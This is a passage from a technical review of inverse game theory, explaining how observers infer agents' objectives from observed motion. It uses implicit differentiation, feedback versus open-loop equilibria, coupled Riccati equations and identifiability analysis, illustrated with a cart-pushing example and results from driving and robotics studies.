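The multiplier is zero unless the gap is exactly at the minimum allowed, in which case it may be positive. When an estimation problem has many such conditions among its constraints, its feasible set has sharp corners, which few solvers can handle.

*Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) moves the either-or conditions out of the estimation problem and into a solver for constrained equilibria, which takes in weights and returns an equilibrium. With the solver alone, estimation would require repeatedly guessing weights and re-solving the game, which is slow. The method is practical because it also computes a derivative, which gives the shift in the equilibrium for a small change in each weight. One solution of the game therefore gives a direction in which to change all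 the weights at once.

Let $z$ hold everything the solver computes: states, controls, costates and multipliers. Suppose first that no limit is active, and let $F(z; w) = 0$ be the equilibrium conditions. If the weights change a little, $z$ has to change so that $F$ stays at zero:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz}{dw} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz}{dw} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}.$$

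This method, called *implicit differentiation*, gives the observer the derivative of the solution without a formula for the solution itself. The observer then uses the chain rule to get the slope of the misfit with respect to each weight, moves the weights a short way downhill, and solves again. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, point out that the derivative takes little extra computation. The solver has already found $z$, so the observer only has to set up and solve one system of linear equations.

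The pushing example with a single move is small enough to do by hand. The unknowns are the two pushes, and the conditions are

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} u_1 + Q_1(1 + u_1 + u_2) \\ 2u_2 + Q_2(1 + u_1 + u_2) \end{pmatrix} = 0.$$

At $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$ the pushes are $-0.4$ and $-0.2$, and the cart stops at 0.4. The derivative with respect to $Q_1$ is

$$\frac{du}{dQ_1} = -\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.24 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

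If player 1 cared slightly more about the cart's position, it would push harder, at a rate of 0.24 per unit of $Q_1$. Player 2 would push less, at a rate of 0.08, and the cart's stopping point would move toward the mark at a rate of 0.16. So if the computed stopping point is 0.016 too far from the mark, raising $Q_1$ by about 0.1 corrects it.

Limits are easy to include. If a limit isn't reached, its multiplier is zero and stays zero under a small change, so the multiplier's derivative is zero. If a limit is reached, the observer adds the equation $g = 0$ to $F$. Suppose player 1 can't push harder than 0.3. At the true weights, it pushes with exactly 0.3, and any $Q_1$ above about 0.64 gives the same motion. The derivative there is correctly zero, so the observer can't use it to decide how to adjust $Q_1$.

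Two cases need special handling. If a limit is tight but its multiplier is exactly zero, the solution has a corner, and the observer has to choose the slope on one side of it. If the matrix $\partial F/\partial z$ has no inverse, Liu and colleagues use a least-squares solution. Neither case occurred in 100 simulations of one robot following another.

### Does handling the limits help?

Liu and colleagues compared their method with joint estimation in simulated ramp merging. One car joins a busy road knowing only the positions and headings of the others, and must infer each driver's target lane and preferred speed while planning its own path. When inferring preferences, the joint-estimation method replaced the limits on how close cars can get with a soft penalty on closeness, but it kept the limits when planning its own path. Each row of the table covers 100 trials.

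| Cars | Method | Time per planning step | Error in inferred preferences | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Differentiable solver | 0.081 s | 0.41 | 1.29 m | 0 |
| 3 | Joint estimation | 0.060 s | 2.39 | 1.32 m | 0 |
| 5 | Differentiable solver | 0.29 s | 0.47 | 1.66 m | 0 |
| 5 | Joint estimation | 0.28 s | 2.15 | 1.70 m | 1 |
| 7 | Differentiable solver | 0.68 s | 0.46 | 1.89 m | 1 |
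| 7 | Joint estimation | 0.63 s | 1.93 | 2.01 m | 7 |

The predicted paths are almost equally good, but the inferred preferences differ by a factor of four or more, plausibly because an estimator that leaves out the limits attributes their effects to preferences. For example, a driver who slows down to avoid hitting the car in front looks like one who prefers to drive slowly. The difference in safety is clear only in the densest traffic.

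With planning steps of a tenth of a second, the method ran in real time for at most three cars. Liu and colleagues cut computation time by more than 60% in the seven-car case by training a neural network to supply the initial guess, though performance dropped slightly. They also tested the method on a wheeled robot that followed another robot and then a person, without knowing where either was going. The method took 0.035 seconds per step on a laptop-class processor.

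The derivative requires only smoothness, so the unknowns don't have to be weights. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* multiplies agent $i$'s cost at step $t$ by $\gamma_i^t$ and estimates $\gamma_i$ as well. A value well below one means that the agent hardly looks ahead. Because $\gamma_i$ enters the equilibrium conditions nonlinearly, the simple least-squares form of the residual method would not work. Across simulated robots and recorded road users, estimating $\gamma_i$ cut the path error by a third on average compared with an existing inverse-game method.

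### Getting it to run in real time

Later work has mostly been about speed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aerial GRIPPER*, built a drone that catches a moving target with a claw. The target wants to reach a known goal and to avoid the drone, and the drone has to infer four weights while chasing it. Looking 20 steps ahead with three acceleration components per step, the matrix in the derivative is 60 by 60. Chen and colleagues never invert it or even write it out. They need only its inverse times one vector, call it $\xi$, so they solve $H\xi = v$, where $H$ is the matrix and $v$ is the slope of the misfit with respect to each control. Starting from a guess, they repeat the correction

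$$\xi \leftarrow \xi - \alpha\,(H\xi - v),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. The product $H\xi$ comes from seeing how the slope of the target's cost changes when its controls move slightly in the direction $\xi$.

In simulation, a step took 19.7 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for the same approach with the matrix inverted and 78.7 for joint estimation. The method is simple partly because the derivative that Chen and colleagues write down is an approximation, which holds the drone's own plan fixed when the target's weights change. In the one-move pushing example, the same shortcut would give $-0.2$ instead of $-0.24$ for player 1's response, because it leaves out player 2's easing off. The direction is right but the size is somewhat off, and this error matters less when the estimator corrects itself fifty times a second.

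Joint estimation was the slowest method in this comparison but predicted the target's path best, with an average error of 2.9 millimetres against 8.1 for the new method. However, its cosine error in the weights was nearly thirty times larger, 0.058 against 0.002. Chen and colleagues explain that joint estimation minimises the path error directly, and that quite different weights can produce similar paths over a short horizon. They conclude that neither error can be used as a substitute for the other. The drone caught the target in 96% of runs with joint estimation and in all of them with the new method. Both methods infer the target's objective, and both did much better than assuming that the target keeps a constant velocity, which succeeded in 58% of runs.

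These results come from an easy setting, with only two players and soft penalties instead of hard limits. The target's planner also solved the same kind of game with full knowledge of the drone's objective. As in the ramp-merging study, the researchers who ran the comparison had invented the method competing with joint estimation.

Any method of this kind has to solve a game for every update of the weights, so it can't be much faster than its game solver. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives an idea of how fast current solvers are with several players and hard limits. In races between four model cars, planning 20 steps ahead typically took under 130 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues needed 23 updates on average with seven cars. At 130 milliseconds each, those updates would take about three seconds, which is far too long in traffic.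 Starting each solution from the previous one saves a good deal of time.

Simpler problems can be solved much faster. *NashOpt* (2025), a Python library for computing equilibria, recovered five unknown parameters of a game between ten agents in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds. That game had quadratic costs, no dynamics and no noise, so these times are weak evidence of how fast recovery would be for cars.

Another way to save time is to do the slow computation beforehand. Jain and colleagues use the derivative of the game solver to train a neural network on recorded interactions. Training takes about 14 hours, but the network can then infer objectives without the solver, producing a thousand candidates in about 7 milliseconds. Together, these candidates represent how uncertain the observer should be.

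Their experiments also show a failure that a faster method would not fix. When a car approaches a junction where it may go straight on or turn left, both goals predict nearly the same motion until it gets there, so the likelihood is almost flat over a wide range of goals. A maximum-likelihood method still returns one goal, and which one is close to arbitrary. In the run they describe, the method returned "straight on" and the robot drove ahead on that basis. By the time the other car turned left, it was too late to avoid a collision.

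## What changes when agents respond to each other as they go?

The estimation methods described so far assume an open-loop equilibrium, but real drivers watch each other and adjust. In a feedback equilibrium, each player chooses its moves knowing that the others will react to the result, so it may act partly to influence those reactions. The open-loop model leaves out this motive. An observer who uses the wrong model can get the weights slightly wrong or miss an agent's objective altogether.

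### Working backwards from the last move

We find a feedback equilibrium by working backward from the last move. Nobody can react to that move, so the players face a one-move game. Solving this game for every possible state gives each player's cost from that state. Those costs then serve as the final costs for the second-to-last move, which makes it a one-move game too, and we repeat this back to the first move.

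The *value function* $V_i(t,x)$ is the cost that player $i$ has yet to pay from step $t$ onwards if the state is $x$ and everyone plays the equilibrium. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s cost at a single step and $\pi_{-i}$ the other players' rules. Then

$$V_i(t,x) = \min_{u_i}\Big\{ c_i(t,x,u_i) + V_i\big(t+1,\; f(x,\,u_i,\,\pi_{-i}(t,x))\big)\Big\},$$

and $V_i(T+1,x)$ is the cost of the final state. All the players' minimisations have to hold at once. Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, describe this as a sequence of nested equilibrium problems, one for each time step.

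Because the rules cover every state, they remain an equilibrium even after something unexpected happens. If a bystander bumps the cart in the pushing example, feedback players base their next push on the cart's new position, while open-loop players continue with the pushes they had planned for a different position.

In the pushing example with $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$, suppose the cart stands at $x(2)$ before the last move. Player 1 pushes by $-x(3)$ and player 2 by half as much, so $x(3) = 0.4\,x(2)$. The two pushes are $-0.4\,x(2)$ and $-0.2\,x(2)$. Adding up what each player still has to pay gives

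$$V_1(2,x) = \tfrac12\,(1 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2)\,x^2 = \tfrac12\cdot 1.32\,x^2,$$

$$V_2(2,x) = \tfrac12\,(1 + 2\cdot 0.2^2 + 0.4^2)\,x^2 = \tfrac12\cdot 1.24\,x^2.$$

The first move is now a one-move game in which the weights on the cart's position are 1.32 and 1.24 instead of 1 and 1. Player 1 pushes by $-1.32\,x(2)$ and player 2 by $-0.62\,x(2)$, so

$$x(2) = \frac{1}{1 + 1.32 + 0.62} = 0.340, \qquad x(3) = 0.4 \times 0.340 = 0.136.$$

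The same costs therefore produce two different motions:

| | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cart's position, $x(1), x(2), x(3)$ | 1, 0.323, 0.129 | 1, 0.340, 0.136 |
| Player 1's pushes | −0.452, −0.129 | −0.449, −0.136 |
| Player 2's pushes | −0.226, −0.065 | −0.211, −0.068 |
| Player 1's cost | 0.6707 | 0.6771 |
| Player 2's cost | 0.6155 | 0.6162 |

Both players push less on the first move under feedback, because each relies partly on the other to respond to the remaining distance. If the cart is 0.1 further from the mark after the first move, player 1 will push 0.04 harder on the second and player 2 will push 0.02 harder. Player 2 reduces its first push by about 7% and player 1 by 0.6%, because player 1's response is twice as strong as player 2's. Both end up slightly worse off than under open-loop play.

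### The Riccati equations

The same calculation works for any linear-quadratic game. Suppose the dynamics are $x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + \sum_j B_j u_j(t)$ and player $i$'s cost at each step is $\tfrac12 x^\top Q_i x + \tfrac12 u_i^\top R_i u_i$, with the same state cost at the end. Then every value function is quadratic, $V_i(t,x) = \tfrac12 x^\top P_i(t)\,x$, and every rule is linear, $u_i(t) = -K_i(t)\,x(t)$. The matrix $K_i(t)$ holds player $i$'s *feedback gains*, which set how strongly the player reacts to each state variable. In the pushing example, the gains on the last move are 0.4 and 0.2.

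Setting each player's slope to zero at step $t$ gives

$$R_i K_i(t) = B_i^\top P_i(t+1)\,F(t), \qquad F(t) = A - \sum_j B_j K_j(t),$$

where $F(t)$ carries the state forward once everyone has reacted. The value matrices then follow from

$$P_i(t) = Q_i + K_i(t)^\top R_i K_i(t) + F(t)^\top P_i(t+1)\,F(t), \qquad P_i(T+1) = Q_i.$$

These are called the *coupled Riccati equations* because $F(t)$ contains every player's gains, which means no player's gains can be computed alone. A computer solves one set of linear equations for all the gains at the last step, updates the value matrices, and repeats this for each earlier step. In the pushing example, $P_1(2) = 1.32$ and $P_2(2) = 1.24$.

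The open-loop conditions differ from these in one term. The costate measures how a small change in the state affects player $i$'s objective. The open-loop recursion passes the future costate back through $A$ alone, while the feedback recursion uses $A - \sum_{j\neq i} B_j K_j$, which includes the other players' reactions. In the pushing example, player 1's costate at $x(2)$ is 1.4 times $x(2)$ in the open-loop case and 1.32 times $x(2)$ in the feedback case. The feedback value is lower because player 2 will remove 0.2 of each extra unit of distance, which reduces player 1's costate by $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ times $x(2)$.

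That extra term makes the inverse problem harder. The equations no longer split by player, because player 1's equation now contains player 2's gain, which describes how player 2 would have pushed if the cart had been elsewhere. A single recording shows each control at only one state per time step, so in general it does not reveal the gain.

The difference disappears in games with a single move, where there is nothing to react to, so the one-move calculations in the earlier sections hold for both equilibria. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) notes that the two equilibria also produce the same path in two-player zero-sum linear-quadratic games, provided each equilibrium is unique. When the players' interests only partly conflict, as in traffic, the paths often differ greatly.

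Real agents may also fall between the two extremes, as when a driver sees the car ahead but not the one in the blind spot. Janani S K and colleagues derive Riccati-like equations for games in which each player sees only some of the others, but they solve only the forward problem.

### Fitting feedback data with the open-loop model

Suppose the two people with the cart play the feedback equilibrium, and an observer records the positions 1, 0.340 and 0.136 perfectly but assumes open-loop play. From the positions alone, the open-loop model gives only the combination $Q_1 + Q_2/2$, whose true value is 1.5. The last move gives

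$$Q_1 + \tfrac12 Q_2 = \frac{x(2) - x(3)}{x(3)} = \frac{0.204}{0.136} = 1.5,$$

which is correct, because nobody reacts after the last move. The first move gives

$$Q_1 + \tfrac12 Q_2 = \frac{x(1) - x(2)}{x(2) + x(3)} = \frac{0.660}{0.476} = 1.39.$$

The observer reads the players' reliance on each other as a lack of interest in the mark.

Joint estimation must fit both moves with one value. The open-loop path closest to the readings has a value of about 1.39, which is 7% too low, yet it misses each of the two later positions by less than 0.005. A position sensor with an error of one percent of the starting distance would hide that misfit, so the observer would have no reason to doubt the weights.

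Recording the pushes as well reveals the problem but doesn't remove it. The open-loop equations then give $Q_1 = 0.94$ and $Q_2 = 0.89$ from the first move, but $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$ from the second. A least-squares fit ends up near the first pair because the first pushes are larger. Player 2 would then seem to care less about the cart than player 1, although they care equally and the difference arises because player 2 has the more responsive partner.

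With the feedback equations, the weights $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$ fit the positions exactly, but Li and colleagues prove that another pair does too.

### Objectives that the open-loop model cannot see

The bias is small in the pushing example, but it can be total when one agent's aim is to influence another. Li and colleagues give a case in which player 1 wants player 2 to stand at the origin and doesn't care about its own position, while player 2 wants to catch player 1. Both players also want to limit their effort.

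A smaller version of this example has positions on a line, two moves, and every weight equal to 1. Player 1 starts at 0 and player 2 at 1. In the open-loop equilibrium, player 2's moves are fixed, so player 1 cannot affect them. Moving would take effort and gain player 1 nothing, so player 1 stays at 0, and player 2 goes from 1 to 0.4 to 0.2.

In the feedback equilibrium, player 1 knows that player 2 will close half the remaining gap on the last move, so it steps back to −0.071 to draw player 2 in faster. Player 2 goes from 1 to 0.357 to 0.143, which is closer to where player 1 wants it.

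An open-loop fit cannot recover player 1's objective from this behaviour, because under that model the weight on player 2's position has no effect on any player's moves, so every value fits equally well. Nor would it help to assume that player 1 itself wants to be at the origin, since player 1 started there and moved away.

Li and colleagues also tried a version in which both players want to catch each other but player 1 misjudges player 2's position by a factor of two. The feedback path was robust to this error, unlike the open-loop path.

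### A solver for feedback games

For cars, the equations are harder to solve because the dynamics are nonlinear. An exact solution would need a rule for every state the cars could reach, and there is generally no formula for it. Li and colleagues approximate the game near one path at a time, using an existing solver called iLQGames. The solver starts with a guess at the path, approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic near that path, and solves the Riccati equations. It then simulates the cars under the resulting rules to get a new path, and repeats until the path settles.

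Their inverse method wraps a search for the weights and the unknown starting state around this solver. It looks for the pair whose feedback equilibrium path has the smallest misfit to the measurements. The misfit is the same sum of squares as in joint estimation, taken only over the time steps with measurements. Each round has four steps:

1. Solve the game approximately for the current weights and starting state, keeping the linear-quadratic game from the final pass.
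2. Use that game to work out how the misfit changes with the starting state, and move the starting state a short way downhill.
3. Solve the game again from the new starting state.
4. Work out how the misfit changes with each weight, and move the weights a short way downhill.

A line search chooses the size of each step so that the misfit falls. The rounds stop when the weights hardly change or when they reach a set limit. Solving the game also estimates the speeds and the motion on the hidden stretch of road, so the method needs no separate smoothing stage.

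The slopes in steps 2 and 4 are approximate. Changing a weight changes the path, which in turn changes the linear dynamics and quadratic costs that the solver built around that path. Li and colleagues hold those dynamics and costs fixed when they compute the slopes. For example, if a larger weight makes a car go faster, the same turn of the wheel moves it further sideways, but they compute the slope as if steering had the same effect as before. In the pushing example, the slopes would be exact because the dynamics are already linear and the costs quadratic.

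The authors argue that the fixed approximation is good enough for small changes in the weights. In their tests the misfit fell steadily on average, which suggests that the slopes usually lead toward a lower misfit. The search may still not find the best weights, because the problem is nonconvex and the game solver finds only an approximate, local equilibrium.

### How well it works

Li and colleagues mainly tested their method on the leader and follower from the first section, with the same missing speeds and blocked view. They generated 10 noisy data sets at each of 10 noise levels, and repeated the study with noisy readings of the full state at every step. They compared their method with the open-loop joint estimation of Peters and colleagues.

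Li and colleagues scored both methods by solving the feedback game with the inferred weights and comparing the resulting path with the true one. They did this from the original starting state and from new ones. The feedback method came closer to the true path in both cases, with full and with partial data. Its misfit to the measurements grew with the noise, as expected. They show the results as curves and give no error figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

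A second test added a third vehicle. The follower now wants to stay close to the leader without hitting the newcomer, and its cost includes

$$-\tfrac12 \log\big(d^2\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the follower and the third vehicle. This term grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero and falls off slowly as they separate. It makes the follower's cost nonconvex, because passing the third vehicle on either side is better than driving through it. The game has 12 state variables, 30 time steps and five unknown weights. The nonconvex term caused numerical trouble for the baseline solver, so Li and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights to the loss. The feedback method again inferred better weights, including when speeds and nine time steps were missing.

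These comparisons show that assuming a feedback equilibrium helps when agents actually play one. All the data came from feedback play, and the baseline's weights were judged in a game it was not designed for. The two-vehicle test is especially hard for an open-loop method because the leader's objective, apart from effort, depends only on the follower's lane, and the weight on that term has no effect in an open-loop game. The leader also starts in the target lane, so an open-loop leader would drive straight ahead whatever its weights. Li and colleagues did not run the reverse test, in which the agents follow fixed plans and the feedback method has the wrong model.

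The loss from assuming open-loop play could be much smaller for two drivers who each want to get somewhere and only have to avoid each other. Peters and colleagues tested their method on such drivers but generated the data from open-loop play, so we can't tell from either study which model is the better default for real traffic.

### Recovering the strategies first

An observer with many recordings of the same players can avoid repeatedly solving the game by first estimating each player's feedback gains, then finding which cost functions would make those gains an equilibrium. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) does this for continuous-time linear-quadratic games in which random disturbances affect the state.

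The noise here disturbs the cart's motion, as gusts of wind would, and the observer records every state and control exactly. If the cart always started at 1 and nothing disturbed it, every recording would be identical. The noise is useful because it puts the cart in different places at the same time step, so the observer can see how each player reacts to the cart's position.

Suppose that before the last move the cart stands at 0.3 in one recording and 0.4 in another. Player 1 pushes by $-0.12$ and $-0.16$ respectively, and player 2 by $-0.06$ and $-0.08$. The gains must be 0.4 and 0.2, so 0.4 of the distance remains after both pushes. Substituting into $R_iK_i = B_i^\top P_i F$ gives $0.4 = 0.4\,Q_1$ and $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4\,Q_2$, so the weights $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are both 1.

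With the gains known, the Riccati equations split by player again and become linear in each player's cost parameters. The extra term that caused the trouble earlier, the reaction of the other players, is now a known number. The full method has three stages:

- It estimates the gains at each moment by least squares across the recordings.
- It puts the gains into the Riccati equations and solves a linear system for each player's costs.
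- It subtracts the motion that the dynamics predict from the motion that occurred, and uses the spread of the remainder to estimate the size of the disturbances.

The second stage can use the ordinary Riccati equations, with no term for the noise, because the disturbances don't change how the players should act. If a gust adds a random amount with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to the cart's final position, the expected squared distance rises by $s^2$ however hard either player pushes. This increases both players' expected penalties but gives neither a reason to change its push.

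The test used two players, a state with two variables and 20 recordings, and was repeated ten times. It compared the observed motion with the motion that the estimated parameters produced. The table gives the largest deviation as a percentage of the largest true value, averaged over the repetitions.

| Time steps used | Average state | Average control | Variance of state | Variance of control | Run time |
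|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% | 1.4 s |
| 50 | 0.10% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 13% | 3.3 s |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.2 s |
| 500 | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 16.8 s |

Increasing the number of time steps from 100 to 500 barely improves the variances. More recordings would help, since each one is a fresh sample of the disturbances. All these figures measure how well the behavior is reproduced, not how well the true costs are recovered.

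A unique answer, up to scale, also requires each player to act directly on every state variable, as the players pushing the cart do. Drivers don't meet this condition, because turning and acceleration change a car's position only through its heading and speed, and a driver has no direct control over the other car's position. For traffic, the method would therefore find costs that reproduce the gains, but it couldn't identify the true ones.

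Exact recordings are another demanding requirement. Ren and Kamgarpour (2025) relax it slightly in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, where they estimate the gains from exact states but noisy controls. The observer can't run this kind of regression directly if the sensor misses speeds or loses sight of the cars. Li and colleagues' solver handles those gaps but assumes that nothing disturbs the motion.

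### Unsteady hands and shared limits

The argument that noise can be ignored fails when the noise depends on what a player does. For example, people's movements tend to be less precise when they use more force. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) extends the strategies-first method to this kind of noise. Because pushing harder makes players less accurate, they use less force than they would if the noise were constant.

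In the pushing example with one move, suppose player 1's push has a random error with a standard deviation of half the push. Player 1's expected cost then includes $\tfrac12 Q_1 (0.5\,u_1)^2$, which acts like an extra penalty on effort and raises the effort weight from 1 to 1.25. An observer who knew player 1's intended pushes but ignored this effect would estimate $Q_1$ at 0.8 instead of 1. Player 1 would seem to care less about the cart's position than it does, because it pushes more gently to reduce the random error.

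An observer can also mistake the effect of a hard limit for a preference, as in the ramp-merging tests. In *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2026) separate the two when the observer knows the limit and every player's feedback rule. They first fit costs as if there were no limit, which combines the driver's target with the limit's effect. They then compute the limit's multiplier and subtract its effect to get the target. In 100 random games with three players and 20 time steps, the recovered parameters closely reproduced the original behaviour.

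The same work examines whether the inferred costs still predict well when the dynamics change, for example when the same driver gets a different car. For games without hard limits, it proves that when the errors in the weights and the dynamics are small, the resulting error in a player's cost grows at most in proportion to them. The constant in that bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of time steps, so the bound is weak for long games. In a simulated three-car crossing, the typical error grew proportionally for perturbations up to 0.075. At 0.1, the cars no longer followed their original paths through the junction.

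## When do different objectives produce the same observed behaviour?

Even perfect measurements may fit more than one set of cost weights. In the pushing example, if both players react to the cart as it moves, weights of 1/2 and 2 produce exactly the same motion as the true weights of 1 and 1.

*Identifiability* is the question of whether ideal data of a given kind would determine the cost functions uniquely. Write $\Theta$ for the set of costs that the observer is willing to consider, and $D(\theta)$ for the noise-free data that players with costs $\theta$ would produce at equilibrium. If the true costs are $\theta^*$, the *solution set* is

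$$S = \{\theta \in \Theta : D(\theta) = D(\theta^*)\}.$$

The costs are identifiable if $S$ contains only $\theta^*$, usually not counting multiples of it. Whether they are identifiable depends on which costs the observer allows, what the data include, and which equilibrium links the costs to the data.

### Ambiguities that are always there

Multiplying all of a player's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its choices. From motion alone, the observer can therefore learn how player 2 trades the cart's position against its own effort, but not whether player 2 wants the cart at the mark more than player 1 does. Comparing the players requires a common unit, which the known effort weights provide in the pushing example.

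Adding a constant to a cost does not change behaviour either. No agent controls the cart's starting position $x(1)$, so the term $\tfrac12 Q_1 x(1)^2$ is a constant. If that term had its own weight, instead of sharing $Q_1$ with the later positions, that weight could not be inferred from any data.

Some terms vary but are still beyond a player's influence, and these drop out too. Suppose player 1 also cares how hard player 2 has to work, so that $J_1$ gains the term

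$$\tfrac12\, r\,\big(u_2(1)^2 + u_2(2)^2\big).$$

A positive $r$ makes player 1 considerate. The open-loop conditions for player 1 contain only the derivatives of $J_1$ with respect to the state and player 1's own controls. The new term depends on neither, so its derivatives are zero and $r$ drops out of the equations. Player 1 therefore pushes the same way whether considerate or selfish, because in both cases player 1 takes player 2's pushes as given.

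Under feedback play, $r$ does matter. Player 2's last push is $0.2$ times the distance left after the first move, so player 1 can spare player 2 some effort by leaving less distance. Substituting $u_2(2) = -0.2\,x(2)$ turns the new term into an extra penalty of $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.04\,r\,x(2)^2$. Player 1's value weight rises from 1.32 to $1.32 + 0.04\,r$, and with $r = 1$ its first push grows from 0.449 to 0.456. In a general linear-quadratic game, let $R_{ij}$ be player $i$'s weight on player $j$'s effort. The Riccati equation then becomes

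$$P_i(t) = Q_i + \sum_j K_j(t)^\top R_{ij} K_j(t) + F(t)^\top P_i(t+1)\,F(t),$$

where the earlier version had only the player's own effort in the sum.

### Two players who trade places

The second pair of weights comes from a proof by Li and colleagues. Here is what each pair produces under feedback play:

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1/2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart's position | 1, 0.340, 0.136 | 1, 0.340, 0.136 |
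| Player 1's pushes | −0.449, −0.136 | −0.211, −0.068 |
| Player 2's pushes | −0.211, −0.068 | −0.449, −0.136 |

The players have swapped roles. Halving player 2's cost doesn't affect its choices, but it makes player 2's effort weight 1, the same as player 1's, and its weight on the cart's position $Q_2/2$. The players then differ only in their position weights, which are (1, 1/2) in one pair and (1/2, 1) in the other. The cart moves by the sum of the pushes, so swapping these weights between the players doesn't change its motion. This holds for any starting position and any number of moves, so watching the cart for longer wouldn't distinguish the two pairs.

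No third pair fits. The last move leaves a fraction $1/(1 + Q_1 + Q_2/2)$ of the distance, which is 0.4, so $Q_1 + Q_2/2 = 1.5$. Working back to the first move with this sum gives

$$\frac{x(1)}{x(2)} = 2.74 + 0.16\,\Big[Q_1^2 + \big(\tfrac{Q_2}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

The recorded ratio is 2.94, so the squares must add up to 1.25. Two numbers with a sum of 1.5 and squares that sum to 1.25 have to be 1 and 1/2, in one order or the other. (An intermediate formula in the appendix by Li and colleagues lacks a factor of 4, but the affected term depends only on $2Q_1 + Q_2$, so their conclusion stands.)

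Fixing the scale doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the effort weights are already fixed and neither pair is a multiple of the other. Li and colleagues add that some linear-quadratic games don't have this problem.

With real sensors, the observer couldn't rule out any pair of weights on the line between the two exact solutions. For example, the weights halfway between them, (3/4, 3/2), would put the cart at 0.342 instead of 0.340 after the first move, and at 0.137 instead of 0.136 after the second. A position error of one percent of the starting distance would hide these differences.

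Under open-loop play, the positions determine only $Q_1 + Q_2/2$, so every pair with $2Q_1 + Q_2 = 3$ fits them exactly. These pairs run from (3/2, 0), where player 2 is indifferent and never pushes, to (0, 3), where player 1 never pushes.

Measuring the force on player 1's handle distinguishes the candidate objectives under either equilibrium. For feedback play, the force on the first move is either 0.449 or 0.211, which are easy to tell apart. Knowing more about the costs can also resolve the ambiguity. If the observer knew that $Q_1 = Q_2$, the positions alone would be enough.

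| What the observer has | Open-loop play | Feedback play |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Every pair with $2Q_1 + Q_2 = 3$ | (1, 1) and (1/2, 2) |
| Positions, knowing that $Q_1 = Q_2$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Positions and player 1's pushes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Positions and all pushes, effort weights unknown | Only each player's ratio of position weight to effort weight | The same ratios |

### Solution sets and the rank condition

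A force gauge is enough here because the observer already knows so much about the costs. Suppose instead that the observer knows only that the costs are quadratic, but has enough recordings to work out every player's feedback rule exactly. Motion can't reveal more than that about linear feedback players, and many different sets of costs may still fit the rules.

The set is easiest to describe for a game without an end, in which each player uses the same rule $u_i = -K_i x$ forever. The value matrices are then constant, and the equilibrium conditions are

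$$R_{ii}K_i = B_i^\top P_i F, \qquad P_i = Q_i + \sum_j K_j^\top R_{ij}K_j + F^\top P_i F.$$

As in the strategies-first method, known gains make these equations linear in everything that is still unknown. The observer solves the second equation for $P_i$ and substitutes the result into the first. What remains is one linear system per player,

$$M_i\,\theta_i = 0,$$

where $\theta_i$ lists the entries of $Q_i$ and of every $R_{ij}$, and the numbers in $M_i$ come from the dynamics and the gains. Any solution with suitable signs, such as a positive weight on the player's own effort, is a cost that explains the behaviour.

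The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its rows that are not combinations of other rows. The rank of $M_i$ therefore counts the equations that add something new. If player $i$ has $p_i$ unknown weights, the solutions have $p_i - \operatorname{rank}(M_i)$ free dimensions, and scaling always takes up one. The weights are therefore unique up to scale exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}(M_i) = p_i - 1.$$

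This condition is hard to satisfy even with two cars. Near a steady path, the cars behave roughly like a linear-quadratic game with eight state variables and two controls per driver. A general quadratic cost for driver 1 has 36 weights on squares and products of the state variables and three on each driver's controls, for a total of 42. Driver 1's control rule has eight gains for each of the two controls, which give at most 16 independent equations, so at least 26 dimensions of the weights remain undetermined. If the observer allows only squares of single variables, 12 weights remain and a unique answer becomes possible. But such a cost can't represent a wish to stay near the other car, because the squared distance between the cars contains the product of their positions.

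Inga, Bischoff and colleagues derived such sets in 2019 for games without noise, in *Solution Sets for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*. In August 2026, *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* extended the result to players whose pushes are less accurate when they are harder. Its test case has two players and a single state variable that drifts away from zero unless they act. Each player has three weights and one equation, so the solutions form a plane. For player 1, the published numbers work out to

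$$Q_1 + 1.459\,R_{12} = 2.730\,R_{11}.$$

The coefficient 1.459 is the square of player 2's gain. Player 1's true weights were 2 on the state, 1 on its own effort and 0.5 on player 2's effort. It would act exactly the same with weights of 2.73, 1 and 0, or of 0.5, 1 and 1.53, so neither player's behaviour in this game can distinguish the three sets. The second set puts no weight on player 2's effort, while the third puts about three times as much weight on it as on the state.

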